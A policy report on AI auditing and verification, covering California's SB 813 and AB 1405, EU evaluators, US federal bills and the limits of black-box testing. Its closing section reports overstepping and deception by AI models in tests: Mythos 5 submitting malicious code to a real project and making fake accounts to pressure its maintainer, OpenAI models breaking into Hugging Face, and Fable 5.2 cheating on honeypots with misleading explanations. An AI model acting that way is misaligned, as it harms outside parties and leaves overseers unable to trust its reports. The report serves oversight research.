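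By 1 January 2028, the law requires the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, to publish application requirements and criteria for designating IVOs, along with procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The agency has no deadline for designating the first IVO.

According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider at least four things when it writes its criteria:

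- whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses

An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency's procedures for removing an IVO must take account of problems such as false statements in an application, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

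SB 813 sets no minimum level of access to a model and does not mention APIs, weights, training data, internal documents or interviews. The law itself would not prevent an IVO from briefly questioning a company's public chatbot and calling this an assessment. The agency could fill part of the gap by designating only organizations that refuse to issue findings without adequate access. But it could not use SB 813 to make a developer open its systems, because developers are not required to deal with an IVO.

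A developer might hire an auditor anyway because an audit could help in court. Suppose a family sues a chatbot company over a teenager's injury, and the company has had the chatbot audited against a standard identified under SB 813. The law makes the fact that this audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company can present the audit as evidence that it took care, and the family can reply that the auditor never tested conversations with teenagers.

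This provision covers any audit performed to such a standard, whether or not the company did well, so the family could use a critical report just as easily. Developers have some reason to commission an audit if they expect a good result and a reason not to if they expect a bad one, so the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to volunteer.

IVOs have to report to the agency and the California Legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after designation. They must summarize their standards and methods and disclose relevant changes in their governance and funding. They don't have to report what they found at any company, including whether its models passed.

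### How the standards commission disappeared

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. The earliest version would have had the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models as safe, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Certifiers would have competed to sell developers this valuable legal protection.

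By July 2026 the bill no longer included the shield and instead proposed a public commission. The California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would have had seven members, drawn from AI companies, academia, civil society, labour, accounting and the Attorney General's office. It would have written two sets of standards: a "minimum compliance standard" setting out what a system needed to satisfy state law, and an "advanced safety standard" describing a system that did substantially better. IVOs would have checked systems against the advanced standard.

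The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, another trade group, feared that each state would invent its own definition of best practice. In July the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to changes that included letting legislative leaders appoint two of the commissioners and adding the sentence about audits being relevant in court.

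On 24 August, amendments removed the commission and both sets of standards. The remaining duties went to the Government Operations Agency, which must consider existing standards and set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate accepted the changes 37–0 on 30 August.

The state will therefore decide who is qualified to judge an AI system, but not how safe the system has to be. Some of the bill's supporters had wanted it to do both. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, backed SB 813 and AB 1405 in June as companion bills. It praised the version with two sets of standards, under which California would set the desired outcomes for safety, privacy, security and accuracy, but the law that Newsom signed contains no such outcomes.

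### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the loss of the commission in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. The alliance is a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and EY, a large accounting firm.

The alliance called the scheme premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. The state would be approving auditors before deciding which systems needed an audit or what an audit should examine. The alliance also complained that the criteria did not require minimum experience, a track record or outside accreditation. It preferred international standards and thought companies could rely on their own impact assessments and risk management programmes instead of outside audits.

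In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups had made almost the opposite complaint, that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no standards for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee concluded that this gap, more than any lack of interest in audits, was the main obstacle to requiring them. A state can never start if it must have credible auditors before it requires audits and must require audits before it approves auditors. Starting with the auditors seems reasonable, provided that a duty to use them follows.

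The alliance's point about lawsuits is stronger. An audit counts in court if it follows a standard "identified" under SB 813, but the law doesn't specify who formally identifies standards or how. The alliance also feared that companies would feel pressed to buy audits to protect themselves, making the scheme less voluntary. It asked legislators to bar the use of a missing audit to establish negligence. The final law only partly does this. It creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard, but a plaintiff may still point out that a company never sought an audit.

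McNerney's side did not answer these points directly. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, issued by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office at the signing, described the law as a "voluntary flexible framework" whose requirements would ensure that IVOs had the right expertise, credible methods and independence. Whether the requirements will do so depends almost entirely on what the agency writes by 2028.

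### California's register of auditors

Designation under SB 813 is optional for auditors, but registration under AB 1405 will be compulsory. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit".

The ban applies only to covered audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so a firm that checks whether they do would have to register. METR probably would not have to register for a review like its review of Anthropic's risk report, because it was assessing a claim about risk, not compliance with a California law.

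The agency also doesn't have to test an auditor's competence before registering it, so registration is not accreditation. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and an account of its procedures and the standards it uses. The agency publishes this information and issues a number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but customers may still take an official number as a sign of quality.

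A registered auditor may not audit its own work. It also may not take on a client if a financial or business relationship would impair its independence, though it may accept reasonable payment for the audit. It may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The audit team must collectively have the necessary expertise.

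Individual auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit, but they can start the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. The change makes it easier for a small field to recruit, but an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterward has a reason to judge it leniently.

AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access either. Instead, it requires the auditor's report to describe any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. An auditor who never saw a model's full reasoning text would have to say so if that mattered to the findings. The law only requires the auditor to give this report to the client, so outsiders may never see the gaps unless another law requires publication or the client chooses to publish.

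Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards, including the AICPA's code of conduct. On the same condition, it treats their reports as meeting its content rules, provided the reports address the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The agency oversees other auditors itself and can remove them from the register or refer them to the Attorney General.

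The exemption for accountants suits checking records and controls better than testing a language model by attacking it. The Board of Accountancy would have to judge whether a firm's tests for dangerous biological knowledge were any good, which it has never had to do. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, however, so a second set of rules might add little.

The register may be expensive to run. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law lets the agency set fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which would be a minor expense for EY but a significant one for a small non-profit.

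Demand for registered auditors will depend on other laws. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) describes one possibility, a bill from that summer that would require annual independent audits of companion chatbots. Developers that need an Illinois audit might also order one report for both states, since the two framework laws overlap so much. SB 813 encourages this by directing the agency to accept similar reports where practicable.

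### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut's pilot is part of HB 5222, which UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists as Public Act 26-100. According to Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813 and promotes the IVO model, the state will set safety goals and approve up to five IVOs to check products against them. Participation is voluntary. Companies that pass get a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits, so Connecticut rewards a good result, whereas California only notes that an audit took place. A University of Connecticut institute will then recommend whether to make the scheme permanent. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) originally proposed to license IVOs, but legislators reduced it to a feasibility study. *Chapter 426* made the report due on 1 November 2026, but there was no public sign of it by early December.

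### Evaluators and notified bodies in Europe

The AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to hire an auditor. The nearest equivalent to such a requirement is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused.

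Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models with systemic risk. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip them if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but a developer with demanding security rules could find that hardly anyone qualifies.

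The Code describes access in more detail than any of the American laws. Evaluation teams should have adequate time, computing power and information. Where appropriate, they should also have access to a model's activations and gradients and to the version with the fewest safeguards. After release, signatories promise a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The developer chooses the evaluators and decides whether they work through an API, on its premises or on hardware it supplies. The words "adequate" and "appropriate" give the developer wide discretion, but evaluators can at least cite the kinds of access the Code lists.

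These evaluators test models. They do not have to examine whether the company kept its promises, which an auditor in Illinois must do, and no authority approves them.

A notified body is an assessor, often a private certification firm, that a national authority has approved and notified to the European Commission. It must prove its competence and its independence from the companies it assesses. Notified bodies examine certain high-risk AI systems, such as medical devices that use AI, before these go on the market. They do not assess general-purpose models as such, so a notified body might check a diagnostic tool without assessing the language model behind it.

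Most high-risk systems outside regulated products don't need a notified body either. Developers of programs that screen job applicants or score borrowers do their own assessments. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must use a notified body unless they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards.

The AI Act gives a notified body full access to the training and test data for those biometric systems. If the body has tried every other reasonable way of checking the system, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters. No American state has given its auditors such a specific right. For models that might help someone make a virus, the EU relies on a voluntary code instead.

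The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to as late as August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### The rules compared

| | Mandatory or voluntary | Who approves the auditor | Access | Payment | Reporting | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory every year for large frontier developers | Nobody; the developer chooses | "All materials reasonably necessary"; models not mentioned | Developer pays; fee cannot depend on the result | Summary and redacted report published within 30 days | January 2028 |
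| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No minimum | Market rate from the assessed company; fee cannot depend on the result | IVO reports yearly on its methods and funding, not its findings | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration mandatory for auditors; no duty to be audited | Auditors register without a competence test | No right of access; report must disclose material gaps | Reasonable payment allowed | Report goes to the client | January 2029 |
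| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign; signatories use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Nobody; the developer chooses | "Adequate"; can include activations, gradients and versions with few safeguards | Free model access for evaluators after release | Available evaluator reports go to the AI Office | Published July 2025 |
| EU notified bodies | Mandatory for some high-risk systems | National authorities | For biometric systems: documents, data and, as a last resort, model parameters | Developer pays | Certificate if the system passes | Originally August 2026; Commission proposed a delay |

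## Should government test models itself or license private verifiers?

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to choose from that differed on who should examine the companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on private independent verification organizations (IVOs), while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

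Private verifiers may be able to move faster than a federal agency, as their supporters think, but a government that licenses them still needs its own experts to tell a good verifier from a bad one. The FRONTIER Act would also require only about five companies to hire a licensed verifier, which is a small customer base for a market.

### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who call it a "regulatory market". The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators work out the detailed rules and checks and compete for clients. If a regulator's clients keep falling short of the outcome, the government takes away that regulator's licence.

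Self-driving cars would suit a system of licensed private regulators well. The government could cap the number of serious crashes per million miles. One regulator might require certain sensors, while another might monitor driving data and let the company choose its own equipment. Car companies would hire whichever regulator was cheaper or less of a nuisance. But if a regulator was too lax, its clients would soon have too many crashes, and their crash rates would be public.

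The non-profit Fathom applies this idea to AI in its IVO model. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a February 2026 workshop in Paris where Hadfield gave the opening talk. Fathom argues that governments lack the speed and expertise to regulate AI alone, and that conventional regulation tends to check procedures instead of results. It also argues against relying on companies to regulate themselves, because they have no consistent reason to put the public first. Under its model, governments would set outcomes for safety and security and license expert organizations to verify that products meet them. Developers might take part to gain an edge over competitors, some protection from lawsuits, or insurance cover.

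Fathom also expects competition to improve the tests. A typical evaluation uses a handful of prompts, but some failures appear only after hundreds of turns of conversation. In theory, a verifier that learned to test long conversations well would win business from its rivals.

Competition among private verifiers could make testing more or less rigorous, depending on who is buying. A hospital choosing between AI products would want the verifier that finds the most problems, while a developer required by law to hire one might prefer a verifier that finds fewer. Fathom reports that demand is still weak and that venture capitalists hesitate to invest, so there is little evidence of which effect is stronger.

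### Why Congress might prefer private verifiers

*Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defends an early version of what became the FRONTIER Act. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Her office describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" but gives no evidence for this.

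Funding is a better argument for private verifiers. Trahan's office puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million, and the draft would have authorised $100 million a year. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least twice that a year, on average, in their joint evaluation work. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, but it would still have had to compete with AI companies for them.

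The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives another reason not to simply fund CAISI to run the tests: "the tests don't exist yet." If nobody knows how to measure a danger, it makes sense to let several organizations try different methods. The article accepts that the government should control the standard and make verification compulsory for the most powerful models. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law".

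These are good arguments against writing tests into a statute, but they don't rule out government testing. An agency can change its tests without asking Congress, and UK AISI has designed difficult new ones, such as its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The lack of good tests would also make licensing harder, because an official can't easily decide whether an applicant's methods are adequate if nobody has worked out what makes a method adequate.

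The White House easily curbed CAISI's publications, but it would find it harder to silence several private verifiers whose reports also go to state officials. Trahan's office wanted state attorneys general to receive the verifiers' reports and share in enforcement, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". However, an administration that controls licences could still put pressure on the firms that hold them.

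### Why government might do the testing

A government evaluator's salary doesn't depend on whether the developer hires her again. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

A regulatory market needs enough clients for a verifier to survive losing one. If three verifiers divided five developers between them, the largest would have two or three clients and could lose half its income by displeasing one. Car insurers can turn away a bad driver because they have millions of other customers. Verifiers could take on other work, such as checking chatbots or hiring tools, but the demand for it does not yet exist.

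Government evaluators can also use classified information. To check whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct, the tester must know the right answer, which may be secret. Private firms can get security clearances, as defence contractors do, so this argument supports using cleared testers more than using government employees. Requiring clearances would still limit which firms could do the work. A 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have put compulsory testing in the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models before putting them on the market.

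Congress can separate testing from enforcement, letting private verifiers test models while a government agency acts on the results. Food inspectors, for example, can close a restaurant after reading a private laboratory's results. A private verifier that finds a dangerous model can only report it, but because the government can act on that report, this is a weaker reason for government testing than it seems.

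Government testing depends on the agency having enough staff, a weakness the Institute for Security and Technology identifies in a proposal for compulsory CAISI testing before release. Under that proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. An agency of about 30 people might cope with one new model but would struggle if three companies released models in the same month. A longer deadline would help the testers, but then a slow or badly funded office could delay every company in the industry.

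Many safety advocates care more about who sets the standard than who runs the tests. In September, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, signed a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. They did not ask for government employees to do the audits. A private verifier could enforce a strict public standard, while government testing could accomplish little if the standard were too vague for any model to fail.

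### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, brought IVOs into federal legislation. Section 112 would have had CAISI's director license and oversee the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire one. The audits would have taken place twice a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

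The verifier would have checked whether the developer followed its own framework and judged whether that framework was good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promises verifiers "sufficient access to company materials", but as with the Illinois law, it is unclear whether this includes access to models. CAISI could have revoked a verifier's licence for obsolete methods, serious failures of independence or breaking the rules. Verifiers would have been immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited.

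Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. OpenAI later supported it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version still relies on IVOs but no longer overrides stronger state laws.

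The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), moves licensing from CAISI to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. It also separates the verifier's two jobs. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, need an annual audit of whether they follow their frameworks. As in Illinois, the auditor doesn't need a licence. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework and precautions are adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies are in this group.

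This second check would fill a large gap in the Illinois law, which has auditors check only whether a developer kept its promises. An IVO could report that the promises themselves were worthless.

#### How a verification would work

An organization seeking a licence would have to submit a plan covering its benchmarks, methods, staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary could license it only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the organization was independent of the AI industry. The developer would choose from the licensed verifiers.

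The developer would have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. "Personnel" and "systems" clearly improve on Illinois's "materials", because they should let a verifier interview engineers and test models. The bill doesn't mention weights, gradients or versions without safeguards, so the parties could still dispute access to those. A developer that wrongly refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Any security restrictions would have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier's report would have to describe any serious limits on the verifier's access.

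The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have little chance to hide a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If an official thought the redactions went too far, the under secretary could read the full report and decide.

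Between reports, a verifier that learned its earlier approval was no longer valid would have seven days to tell the government. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model, so a company could not avoid it by slightly retraining the model.

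The July bill is weaker when a danger is serious but not imminent. A developer would face no direct fine for rejecting a verifier's advice, although the under secretary's regulations could require some corrections. Hashim and colleagues similarly criticize the revised version, calling it the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

The standard in the July text is also vague. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. In the virus example, the verifier would have to weigh the model's value to millions of users against a small chance of an epidemic. It would need a probability that nobody knows and a way to compare deaths with productivity. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite but defensible answers. Verifiers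 would make most of the important judgments, even though Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard.

### Would developers pick the most lenient verifier?

Since developers choose their verifier, they could shop around for an easy one. Suppose one IVO asks for three weeks with a helpful-only model and interviews with the safety team, while another asks only for a week of API tests. A developer in a hurry would choose the second. The stricter firm would have to relax its demands or lose business, even if everyone there was honest.

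Fathom answers that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate. The July text goes further and requires the under secretary to set out findings that would force revocation. One such finding is that models the verifier approved failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

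The plan approved by the under secretary would help catch crude forms of leniency. If a verifier had promised to test helpful-only models and then used only the public API, an official could discover this by comparing its report with the plan. The official would find it much harder to catch a verifier that ran all the right tests but resolved every doubt in the developer's favor.

A government could eventually identify a bad verifier of self-driving cars from crash figures, but AI catastrophes are too rare for this method to work. If a lenient verifier approved a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 99 percent chance that its record after one year looked as clean as a strict verifier's. The government would therefore learn almost nothing from these records until a catastrophe happened.

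The government would have to look for smaller failures instead, which would require repeating some of the tests. The July bill lets the under secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" findings. A second IVO could do this work and would probably be motivated to find a competitor's mistakes. But if the two disagreed, somebody in the Commerce Department would have to understand both sets of tests well enough to decide who was right. The department would therefore need some of the expertise that supporters of private verification say governments cannot provide.

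It isn't clear that the FRONTIER Act's implementing office would have what it needs to license verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* directs the criticism in its title at the July version. The office would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to one with spare capacity. If no applicant qualified, the duty to hire one would never take effect.

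The threat of revocation is also hard to carry out when there are few verifiers. If the government revoked one of only two licences, several of the country's largest AI developers might have to share the remaining firm or go unexamined for months, so officials might settle for a warning. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs existed and how independent they were. Congress could then at least see whether the market had become too small for revocation to be realistic.

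The July text mostly rules out lawsuits as a second check on verifiers. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity is defensible, because a firm that earned a few million dollars from an assessment could otherwise face billions of dollars in claims, and few firms would accept that risk. But with immunity this broad, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, so the government would have to be willing to revoke it.

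### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act gives verification more force by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called for a law requiring "truly independent monitors" within every AI company. His bill uses IVOs for the evaluations. A verifier would face more pressure than under the FRONTIER Act if its opinion determined whether a company could release a model worth billions of dollars. But the government would also have to approve the model and could reject a weak report.

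The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the main current proposal for government testers. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before developers used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require people to keep overseeing AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three.

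Government evaluators inside a company could learn things that visiting auditors would miss, because they would see a model months before release and could follow a problem from one version to the next. Even though the developer wouldn't pay them, they might still go easy on it because they had become too friendly with the staff, as Edwards warned about embedded evaluators, or because they hoped to move to a much better-paid job there.

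Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call 18 months a very long wait given the speed of AI progress. The July FRONTIER text might be no faster. If the under secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and then licensed a verifier at once, companies would have another year to hire one, for a total of about 18 months.

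None of the bills is close to becoming law. Duball reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties, and Maloy is its one Republican backer.

### Anthropic's proposals

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies but let the evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would not license the evaluators and could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

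Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market depends on a government that can revoke a bad regulator's licence. A company that Clark co-founded circulated a bill that uses private evaluators but doesn't license them. This makes Bullock's criticism much harder to answer for that bill than for the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would also make it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.

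Hashim is openly hostile in his article, but he credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic also had a good reason to want a court involved, because a judge would have made Commerce explain June's export ban. But a court examining the technical evidence from scratch might take weeks, during which a dangerous model could do a lot of harm. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders seem a better compromise, since the Secretary must give written reasons but need not wait for a judge.

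After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the section overriding state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to look for problems.

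| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | IVOs licensed by CAISI | A court, at an attorney general's request | June discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | IVOs licensed by Commerce for the largest developers; unlicensed auditors for compliance | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Since revised |
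| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Government, by refusing approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Anthropic has promised revisions |

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has opted for private auditing without licensing the auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised better internal controls, outside assessments and a committee of independent board members to review their progress. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump as saying the companies are "really going to be policing each other."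 Trump also called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. According to Stan, by 31 December each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

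The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check. The companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor hired first could point out weak standards early, but the company could just as easily go on to write standards that leave little to audit.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor. A company could choose an accounting firm with no experience of attacking language models, a consultancy that hopes to sell it other services, or a specialist such as METR. The published commitments don't name any auditors. Anthropic might cite its arrangement with Accenture's Faculty, but it's unclear whether Faculty's testing of models and safeguards would count as an audit.

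The deadlines also leave open what auditors must be allowed to see. A company could meet its deadline for hiring an auditor whether it opened its internal systems and let the auditor interview anyone or provided only an API key and a folder of policies.

Finally, the auditors have no deadline. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, start the audit in the spring and release several new models before the auditor reported anything.

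## What can black-box testing show, and where does it fail?

Black-box testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability or does something harmful, without access to its weights. It is much worse at proving that a model is safe. Even 10,000 clean results are compatible with thousands of failures a day in a popular product. That estimate also assumes that the test inputs resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Both assumptions often fail, and the second is becoming harder to defend with newer models.

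### The case for testing from outside

A model harms people through what it does. If it gives someone a working recipe for a virus, the harm to the victims is the same whatever its internal activations were.

Tests of behaviour are also easy to repeat. A second group can send the same 500 virus requests to check the first result, or send them to a rival's model to compare the two models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) credits black-box access with finding dangerous abilities before release while keeping security strong. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so a careless tester can't leak them. After release, anyone with an account can run tests, including people the developer would not have chosen.

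In July 2026, UK AISI learned from records of models' actions alone that some had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and had disabled the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The trade news site Forkast puts the total at 122 runs across seven models. Models exceeded the intended scope in ten of those runs, and nine of the ten came from the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

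Small groups can find serious problems too, using a model that is already on sale. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), a researcher using the name peralice describes tests that Goodhart Labs ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 within days of its release. The tests were honeypots, tasks that tempt the model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the next most honest model. Its explanations sounded so honest that peralice at first suspected the automatic grader was wrong. But they gave different numbers from the ones in the code, and would have misled a customer who trusted them. Peralice calls the work "very tentative" because it took only a couple of days.

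Black-box tests are cheap only by comparison with deeper audits. A chatbot can answer a question in seconds, but an agent may work on a task for hours, and the tester pays for the computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that these costs and the pace of releases were straining evaluators. The tests can also endanger outsiders. The same article describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Testers who give a capable agent internet access need good containment even if they have no access to its weights.

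### What a clean result proves

A single run was enough to prove that Mythos 5 would attack a real developer. Clean runs, however many there were, could only have put an upper limit on how often it was likely to attack, without ruling out an attack entirely.

In the virus example, the model failed to refuse 15 of 500 requests. If those 500 were a random sample of the requests covered by the developer's promise, the true failure rate is probably between 1.8 and 4.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A developer that had promised 99 percent refusals could not plausibly attribute this result to chance. To support that promise at the same confidence level, a tester would need to see 299 refusals in a row.

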